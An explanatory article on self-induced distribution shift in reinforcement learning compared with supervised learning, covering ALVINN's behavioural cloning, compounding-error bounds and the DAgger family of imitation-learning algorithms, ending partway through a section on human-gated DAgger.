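# Self-induced distribution shift in reinforcement learning compared with fixed-dataset supervised learning

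## Training on a fixed dataset and training on data the learner gathers

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the data a machine-learning system receives, caused by the system's own outputs. Machine learning fits a rule to examples, and the distribution of those examples is which situations occur and how often. Many rules don't affect this distribution. For example, a program that reads handwritten postcodes does not change how people write. But when a program steers a car, a slight turn to the left changes the next camera image and every image after it. The same happens in reinforcement learning, where a system called the agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward, so its actions determine the data it learns from.

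### A dataset that stays put

Supervised learning is the more widespread form of machine learning and the easier one to analyse. The learner receives inputs paired with correct answers, or labels. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses the case of predicting from a student's average homework grade whether the student will pass the final exam, with last year's students as the examples. Those records exist before training starts, and no rule that the learner tries out can change them. The learner wants a rule h with a small expected error on new students:

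L(h) = E₍X,Y₎∼p [ ℓ(h(X), Y) ]

Here X is an input, Y its label, p the distribution from which students come, and ℓ the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. We can compute the average loss over a sample but not L(h), which is an average over students who have yet to enrol. Using the sample average to estimate L(h) relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same unchanging distribution.

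Suppose a teacher sets aside 1,000 students, fits the rule to the others and then counts its mistakes on the 1,000. The rule was not fitted to those students, so under the i.i.d. assumption they are interchangeable with future ones, and the error measured on them equals L(h) on average. A bound in Seldin's book implies that, for one rule and n held-out examples, the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. (Picking the best of M rules on the same 1,000 students multiplies the bound by M, so a final test needs fresh data.) Error on held-out data therefore predicts error in use if the i.i.d. assumption holds, but the calculation cannot show whether it holds. If next year's students differ from last year's, the held-out students differ from them just as the training students do, so the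 measured error stays as low as before.

### States, policies and the state distribution

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard terms for describing an agent. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a neural network on Atari 2600 video games. The state was the sequence of screens and actions so far, an action was one of the game's legal moves, and the reward was the change in score. A policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game, and the horizon T (some authors write H) is the number of steps in it.

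The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, often with later rewards discounted. It depends on the policy the agent follows, so the same position in a game is worth more to a good player than to a bad one. The value of an action in a state is the expected total if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

With these terms it is possible to see exactly where the policy gets into the data. The probability of any sequence τ of states and actions is a product:

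p_π(τ) = d₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The environment fixes d₀, the distribution of starting states, and P, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The policy sets the probability of the action at each step. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product of these probabilities, so changing the policy changes how likely sequences are, even when d₀ and P stay the same.

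The quantity that matters most for what follows is the state distribution of a policy, written d_π, which gives how often each state comes up when π is in control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it by letting π run from the start of the episode, taking the distribution of states at each step t, and averaging over the T steps. The expected total cost of a policy is then

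J(π) = T · E₍s∼d_π₎ [ C_π(s) ]

where C_π(s) is the expected cost, between 0 and 1, of what π does in state s. The rule h appears once in L(h), inside the loss. The policy π appears twice in J(π), in the cost and also in the distribution over which one takes the average. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the contrast as a kind of mirror image: in supervised learning the distribution stays fixed while the loss varies with the choice of predictor, and in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed while the distribution varies with the choice of policy. The double appearance has a practical cost. Ross and colleagues note that even where the loss in each state is convex (bowl-shaped, so that going downhill leads to the bottom), the objective as a whole is not, because every step downhill also moves the ground.

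### A fork in the road

In an invented example, each episode starts at a fork where the agent goes left or right, and a recorder stores one observation and one reward from the branch the agent took. Policy A goes left 90% of the time and policy B 10%. The reward is 1 on the left branch and 2 on the right. A network trained to spot obstacles misses 2% of those on the left branch and 30% of those on the right.

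| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-branch records in 1,000 episodes | 900 | 100 |
| Right-branch records in 1,000 episodes | 100 | 900 |
| Value of standing at the fork | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Obstacles missed (equally common on both branches) | 4.8% | 27.2% |

The roads, rewards and obstacles are the same in both columns, so all the differences come from the policy's factor in the product above. The network's miss rate is 4.8% on held-out records from policy A, and the guarantee in the previous paragraphs applies in full as long as A keeps driving. The miss rate rises to 27.2% when B drives. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, with driving data recorded by a human annotator, a validation set is usually a random part of the collection and so meets the i.i.d. assumption, but the trained network may act differently from the annotator and reach states that the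 collection lacks.

Retraining the network on B's records may only move the weakness to the left branch, which now supplies a tenth of the data. Reward estimates are also less certain for the branch a policy rarely takes. If rewards varied from trip to trip by a similar amount on both branches, policy A's estimate for the right branch would be about three times as uncertain as its estimate for the left, because it is based on a ninth as many trips and uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trips. A policy that never went right would have no estimate for that branch, no matter how many trips it made.

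### Correlated examples and a moving distribution

Reinforcement learning breaks the i.i.d. assumption in two separate ways, and a remedy for one may leave the other in place.

In data the learner gathers, successive examples depend on each other. The Atari screen refreshes 60 times a second, so each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. Seldin warns that with dependent data the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the bounds guarantee, or may never approach it. For example, if all 1,000 held-out examples are copies of a single one, the measured error is either 0 or 100%, and another thousand copies would not make it more accurate. In *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, a review of how robots should collect data, Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) observe that raising the sampling rate along one path mostly adds redundant points.

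The training distribution also changes when the policy changes. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a network that currently estimates that moving left is the best action, so samples from the left-hand side dominate its training. If an update then makes moving right the best action, the training data switch to the right-hand side as well. They warn that this feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge.

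Distribution shift and correlation between observations are different problems, since each can occur without the other. In the fork example, every episode under a given policy is an independent draw, yet replacing A with B changes the distribution completely. A robot with a fixed policy can, under suitable conditions, settle into a steady long-run pattern of visits, but Sun and colleagues point out that its consecutive observations remain correlated.

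The Atari work used experience replay to reduce both the correlation between successive frames and the shift in the data distribution. The program stored the most recent one million frames, out of ten million in the whole run, and trained on small batches drawn from them at random. Random sampling breaks up the runs of near-identical frames. Mixing frames from many earlier versions of the policy makes the distribution change more gradually, but it still changes because new frames keep replacing old ones. The replayed data are therefore only approximately independent and identically distributed (IID), and Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, heads its discussion of replay with the words "the approximate IID assumption".

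### Labels, rewards and the action not taken

Labels also give a learner more information than rewards do. A label is the right answer, so once a learner knows that a given student passed, it can score any rule on that student, including rules it has not thought of yet. A reward evaluates only the action the agent took. Seldin compares an investor, who sees the next day how every stock did and can calculate what any other portfolio would have earned, with a doctor, who gives a patient one treatment and never learns how the others would have gone. An agent is in the doctor's position, and in Seldin's words, "if it does not try an action, it gets no data from it". Rewards may also come late, and Mnih and colleagues mention delays of thousands of time steps between an action and its result.

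An agent therefore has to spend some of its time on actions that look inferior, because it has no other way to find out whether they are. Researchers call this exploration. In the Atari work, the program chose all of its actions at random at first, and one in ten after a million frames.

The contrast between the two kinds of training is not absolute. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) argues that a reinforcement-learning problem has a supervised equivalent whenever an optimal policy exists, but constructing that equivalent is almost impossible without already knowing an optimal policy. Imitation learning, in which an expert demonstrates the task, supplies the missing labels by using the expert's actions. However, the recorded states are those the expert reached, and the learner's own policy will lead to a different state distribution, d_π.

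### On-policy, off-policy and offline data

Reinforcement-learning methods differ in which policy their training data may come from. On-policy data come from the current version of the policy being trained. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, needs such data, so it has to gather a new batch as the policy changes. Off-policy data come from another policy or from an older version of the same one. Experience replay is off-policy because an earlier version of the network, with different weights, chose the stored actions.

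Offline reinforcement learning learns to maximise reward from a fixed log, with no new interaction. Levine and colleagues describe a log that some behaviour policy, possibly an unknown one, produced once and that stays unaltered during training. Records of past medical treatment would be an example. The dataset is fixed, as in supervised learning, but training aims to find a better policy than the one that produced the log, and a better policy has a different d_π. If policy A's log shows that the right branch gives more reward, the learner should conclude that it is best to go right every time. The new policy then spends all its time on a branch that supplied a tenth of its training data, and the learner cannot test its conclusions before someone puts the policy to use. Levine and colleagues count this distributional shift among the central challenges of the offline setting.

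### Three loops

A learner's outputs can return to it as inputs by three routes, which run at different speeds.

The fastest feedback loop runs within a single episode. When a driving policy drifts towards the verge, the next camera frame shows the verge, and if the training data contain few such views, the next steering decision is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding errors. The loop can occur without learning, since a network with frozen weights can steer itself into unfamiliar states.

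*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes another loop, which runs across training. The data shape the agent's estimates of value, the estimates guide the next policy, and that policy determines which states the agent visits. Chance events early in the data can therefore influence what the agent has the opportunity to learn later.

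In the slowest feedback loop, the system changes the people or environment it learns from. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. Its predictions may be accurate on past data, but if operators use them to reroute traffic, the traffic changes and the predictions no longer hold. This happens even though the program is an ordinary supervised predictor, trained on a fixed dataset under the usual assumptions. Supervised learning avoids self-induced shift only as long as nobody acts on its predictions in a way that changes its future inputs. Researchers often call this effect auto-induced distributional shift.

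In all three loops, the shift may be desirable. A driver who improves should see fewer ditches, and if d_π never changed, the agent would have learned nothing of consequence. Wibowo and colleagues therefore distinguish the mismatch that ordinary policy updates produce from changes in the environment itself. Ross and colleagues let an expert make some of the early decisions while a learner collects data, because the first few policies make many mistakes and visit states that stop mattering as the policy improves. A driver who stays on the road has little use for views from inside a ditch, but also gathers no new data on getting out of one.

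## ALVINN, the van that learned to steer by watching a driver

Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem while developing ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University from 1988 onwards. The network steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van modified to carry cameras and computers. A later version learned from a human driver. Each training example paired a camera image with the driver's steering direction at that moment.

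Researchers call this approach behavioural cloning, meaning supervised learning of an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. It needs no rewards or exploration. ALVINN's training ended before the network took over the steering, so its actions could affect what it saw later in the same episode but not the data it was trained on.

### Simulated roads, then a person at the wheel

Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, as he reported in *ALVINN*, the paper that introduced the system. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 hidden units (the units between a network's input and its output), and produced a steering direction. On new simulated scenes, it came within two output units of the correct direction about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van at half a metre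 per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

Generating the simulated scenes took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on their gentle bends failed on a sharp bend in a real road. Multi-lane roads would have needed a far more complex generator. So Pomerleau replaced the simulator with a human driver and called this method training "on-the-fly".

The network also became smaller. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version with one input for each of the 960 pixels, five hidden units, 30 outputs and just under 5,000 connections. The outputs represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was a smooth hill of activation centred on the driver's direction. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives the hill's height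 as e^(−d²/10) for a unit d places from the centre, so a unit three places away should reach about 0.41. Slightly different views of a road therefore have slightly different target outputs, which are easier to learn than a sudden switch from one unit to the next. To drive, the software finds the most active unit and steers towards the centre of mass of the hill around it.

After a person had driven the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes, the network could take over. It processed 25 images a second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway. Each network drove up to half a mile, until the road ended or it reached a difficult junction. A German system of the time, by Ernst Dickmanns, reached 60 miles per hour on the autobahn, but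 it tracked features that a programmer had chosen, such as painted lines, while ALVINN learned its own features for each kind of road.

### What a good driver leaves out

Training on a person's driving has two faults, and Pomerleau described both.

A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data contain only images taken from there, each labelled with the right steering for that position. When the network drives, it will sometimes stray, and the data contain no examples of steering back. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that a network must learn to return to the road centre as well as to drive accurately.

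The other fault comes from the order of the images. On a long straight stretch, hundreds of nearly identical pictures arrive in a row, all labelled "straight ahead". The learning algorithm, back-propagation, adjusts the weights a little after each example to reduce the error on it. After enough straight road, these adjustments undo the ones made on earlier curves, and the network steers straight ahead everywhere. This fault comes from correlated examples and would arise even if the network never steered the van, whereas the missing views from the roadside matter only because the network does the steering.

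Pomerleau first considered supplying the missing views by having the driver swerve on purpose, so that the camera would record the van returning to the centre. He rejected the idea for two reasons, given in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). Someone would have to switch learning off while the van left the centre and on again while it came back, or the network would also learn to swerve. The driver would also have to swerve in many different situations, which would take time and be dangerous in traffic.

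### Shifted images and computed steering

For each real camera image, Pomerleau used software to produce 14 more, showing what the camera would have recorded if the van had been up to 0.6 metres to the left or right of its true position and pointing up to 6 degrees away from its true heading. Earlier versions used larger shifts.

The calculation assumes that the road is nearly flat and that the camera's position and angle are known. Each pixel of the new image then corresponds to one point on the ground, and the software looks up the colour of that point in the original image. Where the new view includes ground outside the original image, the software has to guess the colours. At first it copied the nearest visible point on the ground, which smeared the painted line sideways at the edge of the image. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, which also determined the correct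 steering, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It then drove badly on real roads, where there is no smear. Pomerleau then extended the image along lines parallel to the road, the direction that kerbs and lane markings follow. On 100 real test images, this reduced the average steering error from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

A shifted image also needs a label, and the driver never steered from that position. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a target point in the middle of the road, some way ahead, and computed the arc that leads to the same point from the shifted position. If l is the distance to look ahead, and d is how far to the side of the target the van would end up by driving straight on, the radius of the arc is

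r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

For a van shifted sideways by s and rotated by an angle θ,

d = cos θ · (d_p + s + l · tan θ)

where d_p is the value of d for the driver's own position, which one can calculate from the arc the driver was following. He found that looking ahead by the distance the van covers in two to three seconds gave stable steering. At about 10 miles per hour, for example, l could be 10 metres. If the driver is going straight and the software shifts the view by half a metre, then d is 0.5 and the label is an arc with a radius of about 100 metres, back towards the centre.

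Both calculations therefore depend on knowing how a flat road looks from another position and where a sensible driver would head, which the recorded data do not contain. Pomerleau did not have to tell the network what a road edge or a lane marking looks like, so the same method worked on dirt tracks and highways. But the method needs a task in which someone can work out both the view from an unvisited state and the right action there. It also covers only states near the recorded ones, so a van two metres off course would again be outside the training data.

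### A buffer of varied examples

To keep the network from forgetting how to handle curves, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training examples. In each cycle, the software took one camera image, computed 14 shifted copies of it, replaced 15 older examples in the buffer with these images, and trained the network once on all 200. According to the thesis, a cycle took 2.5 seconds and training took about 100 cycles, so the network learned to drive from about 100 real images.

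The buffer is an early, small form of the experience replay used in the Atari work, but Pomerleau chose more carefully which examples to discard. Replacing the oldest examples first would fill the buffer with right turns during a long right-hand bend. Replacing the examples with the lowest error keeps the difficult ones, but some are difficult because the driver's attention lapsed and the label is wrong. These would stay in the buffer until the network had learned to copy the mistake. In one version, Pomerleau therefore replaced ten low-error examples and five random ones. In his thesis, he chose which examples to replace so that the average steering direction in the buffer would be as close as possible to straight ahead, since left and right turns are equally common in the long run.

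### How much the remedies helped

Pomerleau compared three networks on the bicycle path. He trained them on a 150-metre stretch that ended in a long right turn, then had them drive at 4 miles per hour over a different 100-metre stretch with a straight section and turns in both directions.

The network trained on the camera images alone soon drove off the right side of the road. The network trained with the shifted copies but no buffer completed the course, but averaged 28.9 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. With both the shifted copies and the buffer, the network averaged 2.7 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm. All three processed the same number of images, so the improvement came from the distribution of the data, not the amount.

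Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning the final right turn, which is the forgetting fault. He did not include a network with the buffer but without the shifted copies in the test, so the comparison does not show how much the lack of recovery examples alone hurt performance. It does show that the two remedies together brought the network close to human accuracy. Pomerleau reported in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that, in a separate test on the same path with fewer fallen leaves, the network's position varied with a standard deviation of 7.2 cm, compared with 5.47 cm for a person.

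Other failures had nothing to do with the network's own steering. One network had trained on a two-mile stretch of highway with grass on the left, and it judged its position by the size of the grassy patch. After four miles of driving, the van came to a bridge with concrete barriers in place of the grass and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene. The bridge would have been there whoever was driving, so this is an ordinary distribution shift. Pomerleau again created the missing data, altering or adding patches in three quarters of the training images, mostly near the upper corners, so that the network stopped relying on the roadside. The best run on that highway then reached 21.2 miles and ended where the width of the road changed. By this time ALVINN was driving at up to 55 miles per hour.

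### How far copying errors can grow

Pomerleau found the problem of missing recovery examples by experience. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave it a general mathematical form. Suppose a cloned policy π disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. If mistakes did not affect later states, T decisions would produce Tε mistakes on average. But a clone's mistakes can change every state that follows, and the guarantee on its total cost J is much weaker:

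J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

As before, the cost of a single time step lies between 0 and 1. The proof has three parts and is simplest when the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

Let ε_t be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in the states the expert reaches at step t. These probabilities average ε over the T steps of the episode, so they sum to Tε. Until its first mistake, the clone takes the same actions as the expert and so reaches the same states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. The probability of at least one mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is no more than Tε.

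If the clone has made no mistakes by step t, its cost at that step is the same as the expert's. If it has made one, it may be in a state where nothing it learned applies, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 for the clone and 0 for the expert. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most the probability of a mistake by that step, which is at most Tε.

Finally, each of the T steps contributes at most Tε of extra cost, so the total is at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the steps at which the clone could make its first mistake, and the other from the steps on which that mistake adds cost.

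The T²ε bound can't be improved in general, because some problems reach it. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and only the first is difficult. The clone gets that step wrong 10% of the time and always matches the expert in the other states the expert visits. Its average error on the expert's states is 0.1 divided by 100, so ε = 0.001. If a wrong first step leads to a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps, and the expert's cost is zero, the clone's expected cost is 10% of 100, or 10, which equals T²ε. When the risk of a mistake is the same at every step, the same argument gives a limit about half as large, εT(T+1)/2, which is 5.05 here and still grows with the square of T.

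### A sequence that goes wrong and stays wrong

Ross and colleagues quote another example, which Kääriäinen published in 2006. A program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and it errs with probability ε. In use, it has to rely on its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can then be

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

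This formula arises in a simple case where each item is 0 or 1 and depends on the previous one, and a wrong input gives a wrong output unless the program slips again. An output is then wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd. The probability of that at step t is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and summing these probabilities from step 1 to step T gives the formula.

After one mistake, the program applies the right rule to the wrong input, so it stays wrong, and only another mistake can correct it. The lecture notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) discuss a similar sequence and point out that an expert who never errs gives the learner no example of the second mistake it would need. Similarly, ALVINN had no examples of steering back to the middle of the road because its driver never left it.

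With ε = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

| Steps (T) | Mistakes if errors did not feed back (Tε) | Expected mistakes in the sequence | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

A held-out test that gives the program the correct previous item at each step would accurately measure an error rate of 0.1%. But over 100 steps, the program makes about 47 times as many mistakes as it would at that rate. Growth slows over longer runs because a program that has completely lost track is still right half the time.

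At ALVINN's 25 images a second, 100 steps is only four seconds of driving. After 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds, T²ε for a network with ε = 0.001 equals T, the highest possible cost, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

### When the worst case does not happen

ALVINN drove for much longer than 40 seconds, so its mistakes can't have behaved like those in the sequence. The clearest case is the network trained on simulated roads, which missed the correct direction by more than two output units on about 10% of new images. Pomerleau reports that it could still follow a simulated road for many miles without leaving it. The road generator had varied the van's position relative to the centre, so the training set paired off-centre views with the steering that corrects them. A small steering error led to an image that the network could handle, and its next few decisions corrected the error.

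The shifted camera images had the same purpose. They do little to reduce the chance of a first mistake, but they undermine the second step of the proof, where a single mistake leads to the maximum loss at every later step. Researchers still disagree about how often practical tasks come close to the quadratic worst case.

In road following, a formula gives the right action in a state that no one has visited, but few other tasks have such a formula. Ross and Bagnell proposed getting the missing examples from the expert instead. Their two algorithms train over several episodes and gradually pass control from the expert to the learner, so the learner's own actions help determine which states the expert demonstrates.

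## Asking the expert to label the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms in 2010, and both had practical drawbacks. One trained a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical when episodes are long or have no fixed length. The other, SMILe, returned a random mixture of the policies from all its training rounds, including some poor ones, so the controller could behave erratically. In 2011 Ross and colleagues introduced Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), which produces a single ordinary policy.

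### The algorithm

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any state, and a supervised learning method that can fit a policy to such examples. It has these steps:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, run episodes in which, at each step, the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ and the learner's current policy π̂ᵢ chooses it otherwise.
3. For every state in those episodes, record the action the expert would take there, whoever actually chose.
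4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole collection.
6. Go back to step 2. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In behavioural cloning, the expert both acts and supplies the labels, but DAgger lets the learner act while the expert labels. If the learner steers a car to the verge, the dataset gains a view of the verge labelled with the expert's instruction to steer back. Pomerleau had to compute such labels from the geometry of a flat road, whereas DAgger can take them from any person or program that can supply the right action.

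The weight β sets how much control the expert has during data collection. Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is plain cloning and needs no starting policy. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each round, for example 1, 0.5, 0.25. Sharing control keeps a poor early policy from wasting episodes, but it also leads to states that the learner would not reach alone. Ross and colleagues prove that the state distributions with and without the expert's help differ by at most 2Tβᵢ, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. With T = 100, this bound is uninformative until β falls below 1%, which happens in the eighth round if β halves each time. The guarantee therefore requires the average of β over all rounds to approach 0.

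DAgger keeps the old data for the same reason that ALVINN needed a varied buffer. If the first clone drifts to the right, the next round consists mostly of views from the right-hand verge with the label "steer left", and a policy trained on these alone could learn to steer left everywhere. Keeping the old data also means that the training set changes less with each round, because the twentieth round adds only a twentieth of the total.

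### From a moving distribution to a series of fixed ones

Training a policy on its own states is circular, because the states depend on the policy that training is supposed to produce. DAgger avoids this by holding the policy fixed during each round of data collection, so the state distribution changes only between rounds and each round yields an ordinary supervised dataset. The remaining step is to show that a policy trained on past rounds will eventually do well on the states it visits itself.

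Ross and colleagues took this step from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a choice before they see its loss. In round i, the loss of any policy π is

ℓᵢ(π) = E₍s∼d_πᵢ₎ [ ℓ(s, π) ]

where πᵢ is the policy in control during that round and ℓ measures disagreement with the expert. The learner commits to π̂ᵢ and only then finds out ℓᵢ. Its average regret after N rounds is

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π)

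The left-hand term is the average loss of the policies the learner used, each measured on data it had not trained on. The right-hand term is the average loss of the best single policy one could pick afterwards using the data from every round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

For example, suppose the learner alone controls four rounds, and its policies disagree with the expert in 30%, 12%, 6% and 4% of the states they visit, an average of 13%. If the best single policy in hindsight disagrees in 5% of the states from all four rounds, the regret is 8 percentage points. At least one of the four policies must do no worse than the average, so it disagrees with the expert in at most 13% of the states it visits itself. If the regret shrinks to zero over further rounds, this bound approaches the disagreement rate of the best policy in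 hindsight.

DAgger picks the policy that best fits all past data, which theorists call Follow-the-Leader. This strategy is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. The loss is strongly convex for the linear models that Ross and colleagues used, but not for the weights of a deep network, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to most modern robot policies. For an episode of T steps, the guarantee also requires about T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited data in each round. With only a few episodes per round, it requires a number of rounds proportional to T², which is on the order of 10,000 for an episode of 100 steps, whereas the experiments used 20.

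### What a single wrong action costs

The argument so far limits how often the policy disagrees with the expert. The cost of those disagreements depends on a further quantity, u. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and stays in control until the end. Later authors call this property recoverability, and a task with a small u is a recoverable one. The guarantee is

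J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T. To see where uTε comes from, begin with the expert in control of the whole episode, and hand the steps to the learner one at a time from the start. When step t changes hands, the learner already controls everything before it, so the state at step t comes from the learner's own distribution. The learner disagrees with the expert there with some probability, and a disagreement costs at most u, because the expert still controls all later steps. Adding up T such changes gives uTε.

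For an episode of 100 steps, the term uTε has these values:

| Recoverability u | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

The bound for cloning, T²ε, is 10 when T = 100 and ε = 0.001. DAgger's bound is a hundred times smaller if u = 1 and the same if u = 100. Ross and colleagues point out that u is at most 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the expert, and that it stays small if the expert can recover within a few steps. If one steering error sends a car over a cliff, the cost continues for the rest of the episode, and u can be as large as T.

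In the bound for cloning, ε is the error on the states the expert visits, whereas here it is the error of the best single policy on all the states that the successive learners visited, including the views from the verge. These states are more varied, so the error on them may be larger. DAgger's term is smaller than cloning's only if u times its ε is less than T times cloning's ε. For example, if DAgger's ε is 20 times cloning's, u has to be below 5 in an episode of 100 steps. The O(1) term can also be larger than a uTε of 0.1, so the formula is more useful for showing how cost grows with episode length than for predicting the cost of a particular policy.

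Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How to Guide Your Learner*, 2023) argue that the recoverability condition often fails in tasks with serious risks, because it requires every wrong action to do little harm. In their method, the expert takes over only when the learner's action would cost more than a threshold p. The extra cost is then at most pT + δT²ε, where δ is the share of steps the expert controls and ε is the error on those steps. With p = 0, the expert is always in control, so δ = 1 and the bound is the same as for cloning. If a threshold of 0.005 reduced δ to 5%, with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 as before, the bound would fall from 10 to 1. The method requires an estimate of how much each wrong action costs, which DAgger never uses.

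DAgger can produce a bad policy because it does not account for the cost of mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car learning to drive beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off immediately could have a low rate of disagreement with the expert. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, runs the learner up to a random step, tries one action, lets the expert finish the episode, and records the total cost from that step on. The learner is then trained to choose actions for which this cost is low. This can fail when the expert is more skilled than the learner. If the expert can drive a narrow cliff road that the learner will never master, the recorded costs favour that road, and the learner may take it and eventually fall,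 even though it could have driven a longer, safer one.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Super Tux Kart is a racing game, and the track in this experiment floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

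Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. Ross and colleagues plotted falls against the total number of examples, so a larger dataset does not explain the difference between the methods.

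In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions exactly. The learner saw only features of the image and decided which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. The stages were randomly generated and averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

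The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before it reached one, so its demonstrations did not show how to get free. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies learned to escape. The best version of DAgger, which halved β each round, averaged 3,030 units. Dropping β to 0 after the first round gave slightly less, 2,980, perhaps because the early data then contained too many copies of Mario stuck in the same spot. When β shrank by only a tenth per round, learning was much slower and performance was still rising when the experiment ended. SEARN, an older method, was unstable when it completely replaced the old policy each round.

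The same setting of SEARN worked about as well as DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the learner reads words one letter at a time and uses its previous guess as an input for the next letter. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters, and each test used a held-out tenth of the words. Reading every letter separately gave 82% of characters correct. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always supplying the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained on the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only the 26 inputs that encode the previous letter, not the 128 pixels of the current one. This may be why discarding old policies did no harm here, and why DAgger gained less than in the games.

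All of these learners were linear models. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations (2016)* reports that on-policy labelling can beat ordinary demonstrations with linear models, but that the two may perform about equally well with deep networks and enough data.

### What the expert has to put up with

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of DAgger. Labelling states that the robot chose is tedious for people, early policies can take a real robot into dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computation. The danger is visible in simulation, where the policies DAgger ran to collect data for a humanoid learning to walk earned over 80% less reward than the expert.

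People also tend to label badly when they have no control. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, watches what the car does and adjusts. When β is 0, the car ignores the driver's steering. When β is between 0 and 1, control switches at random between the driver and the learner, which can feel like a delay in the steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare this to the way a pilot can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting. In their simulated driving test, DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, as β fell and the learner took more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels had become worse.

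### Takeovers, noise and interventions

In human-gated DAgger, Kelly and colleagues' remedy, the learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to a safe position and returns control. Only the steps the expert drives go into the dataset, so each label is an action the expert took with full control of the car.

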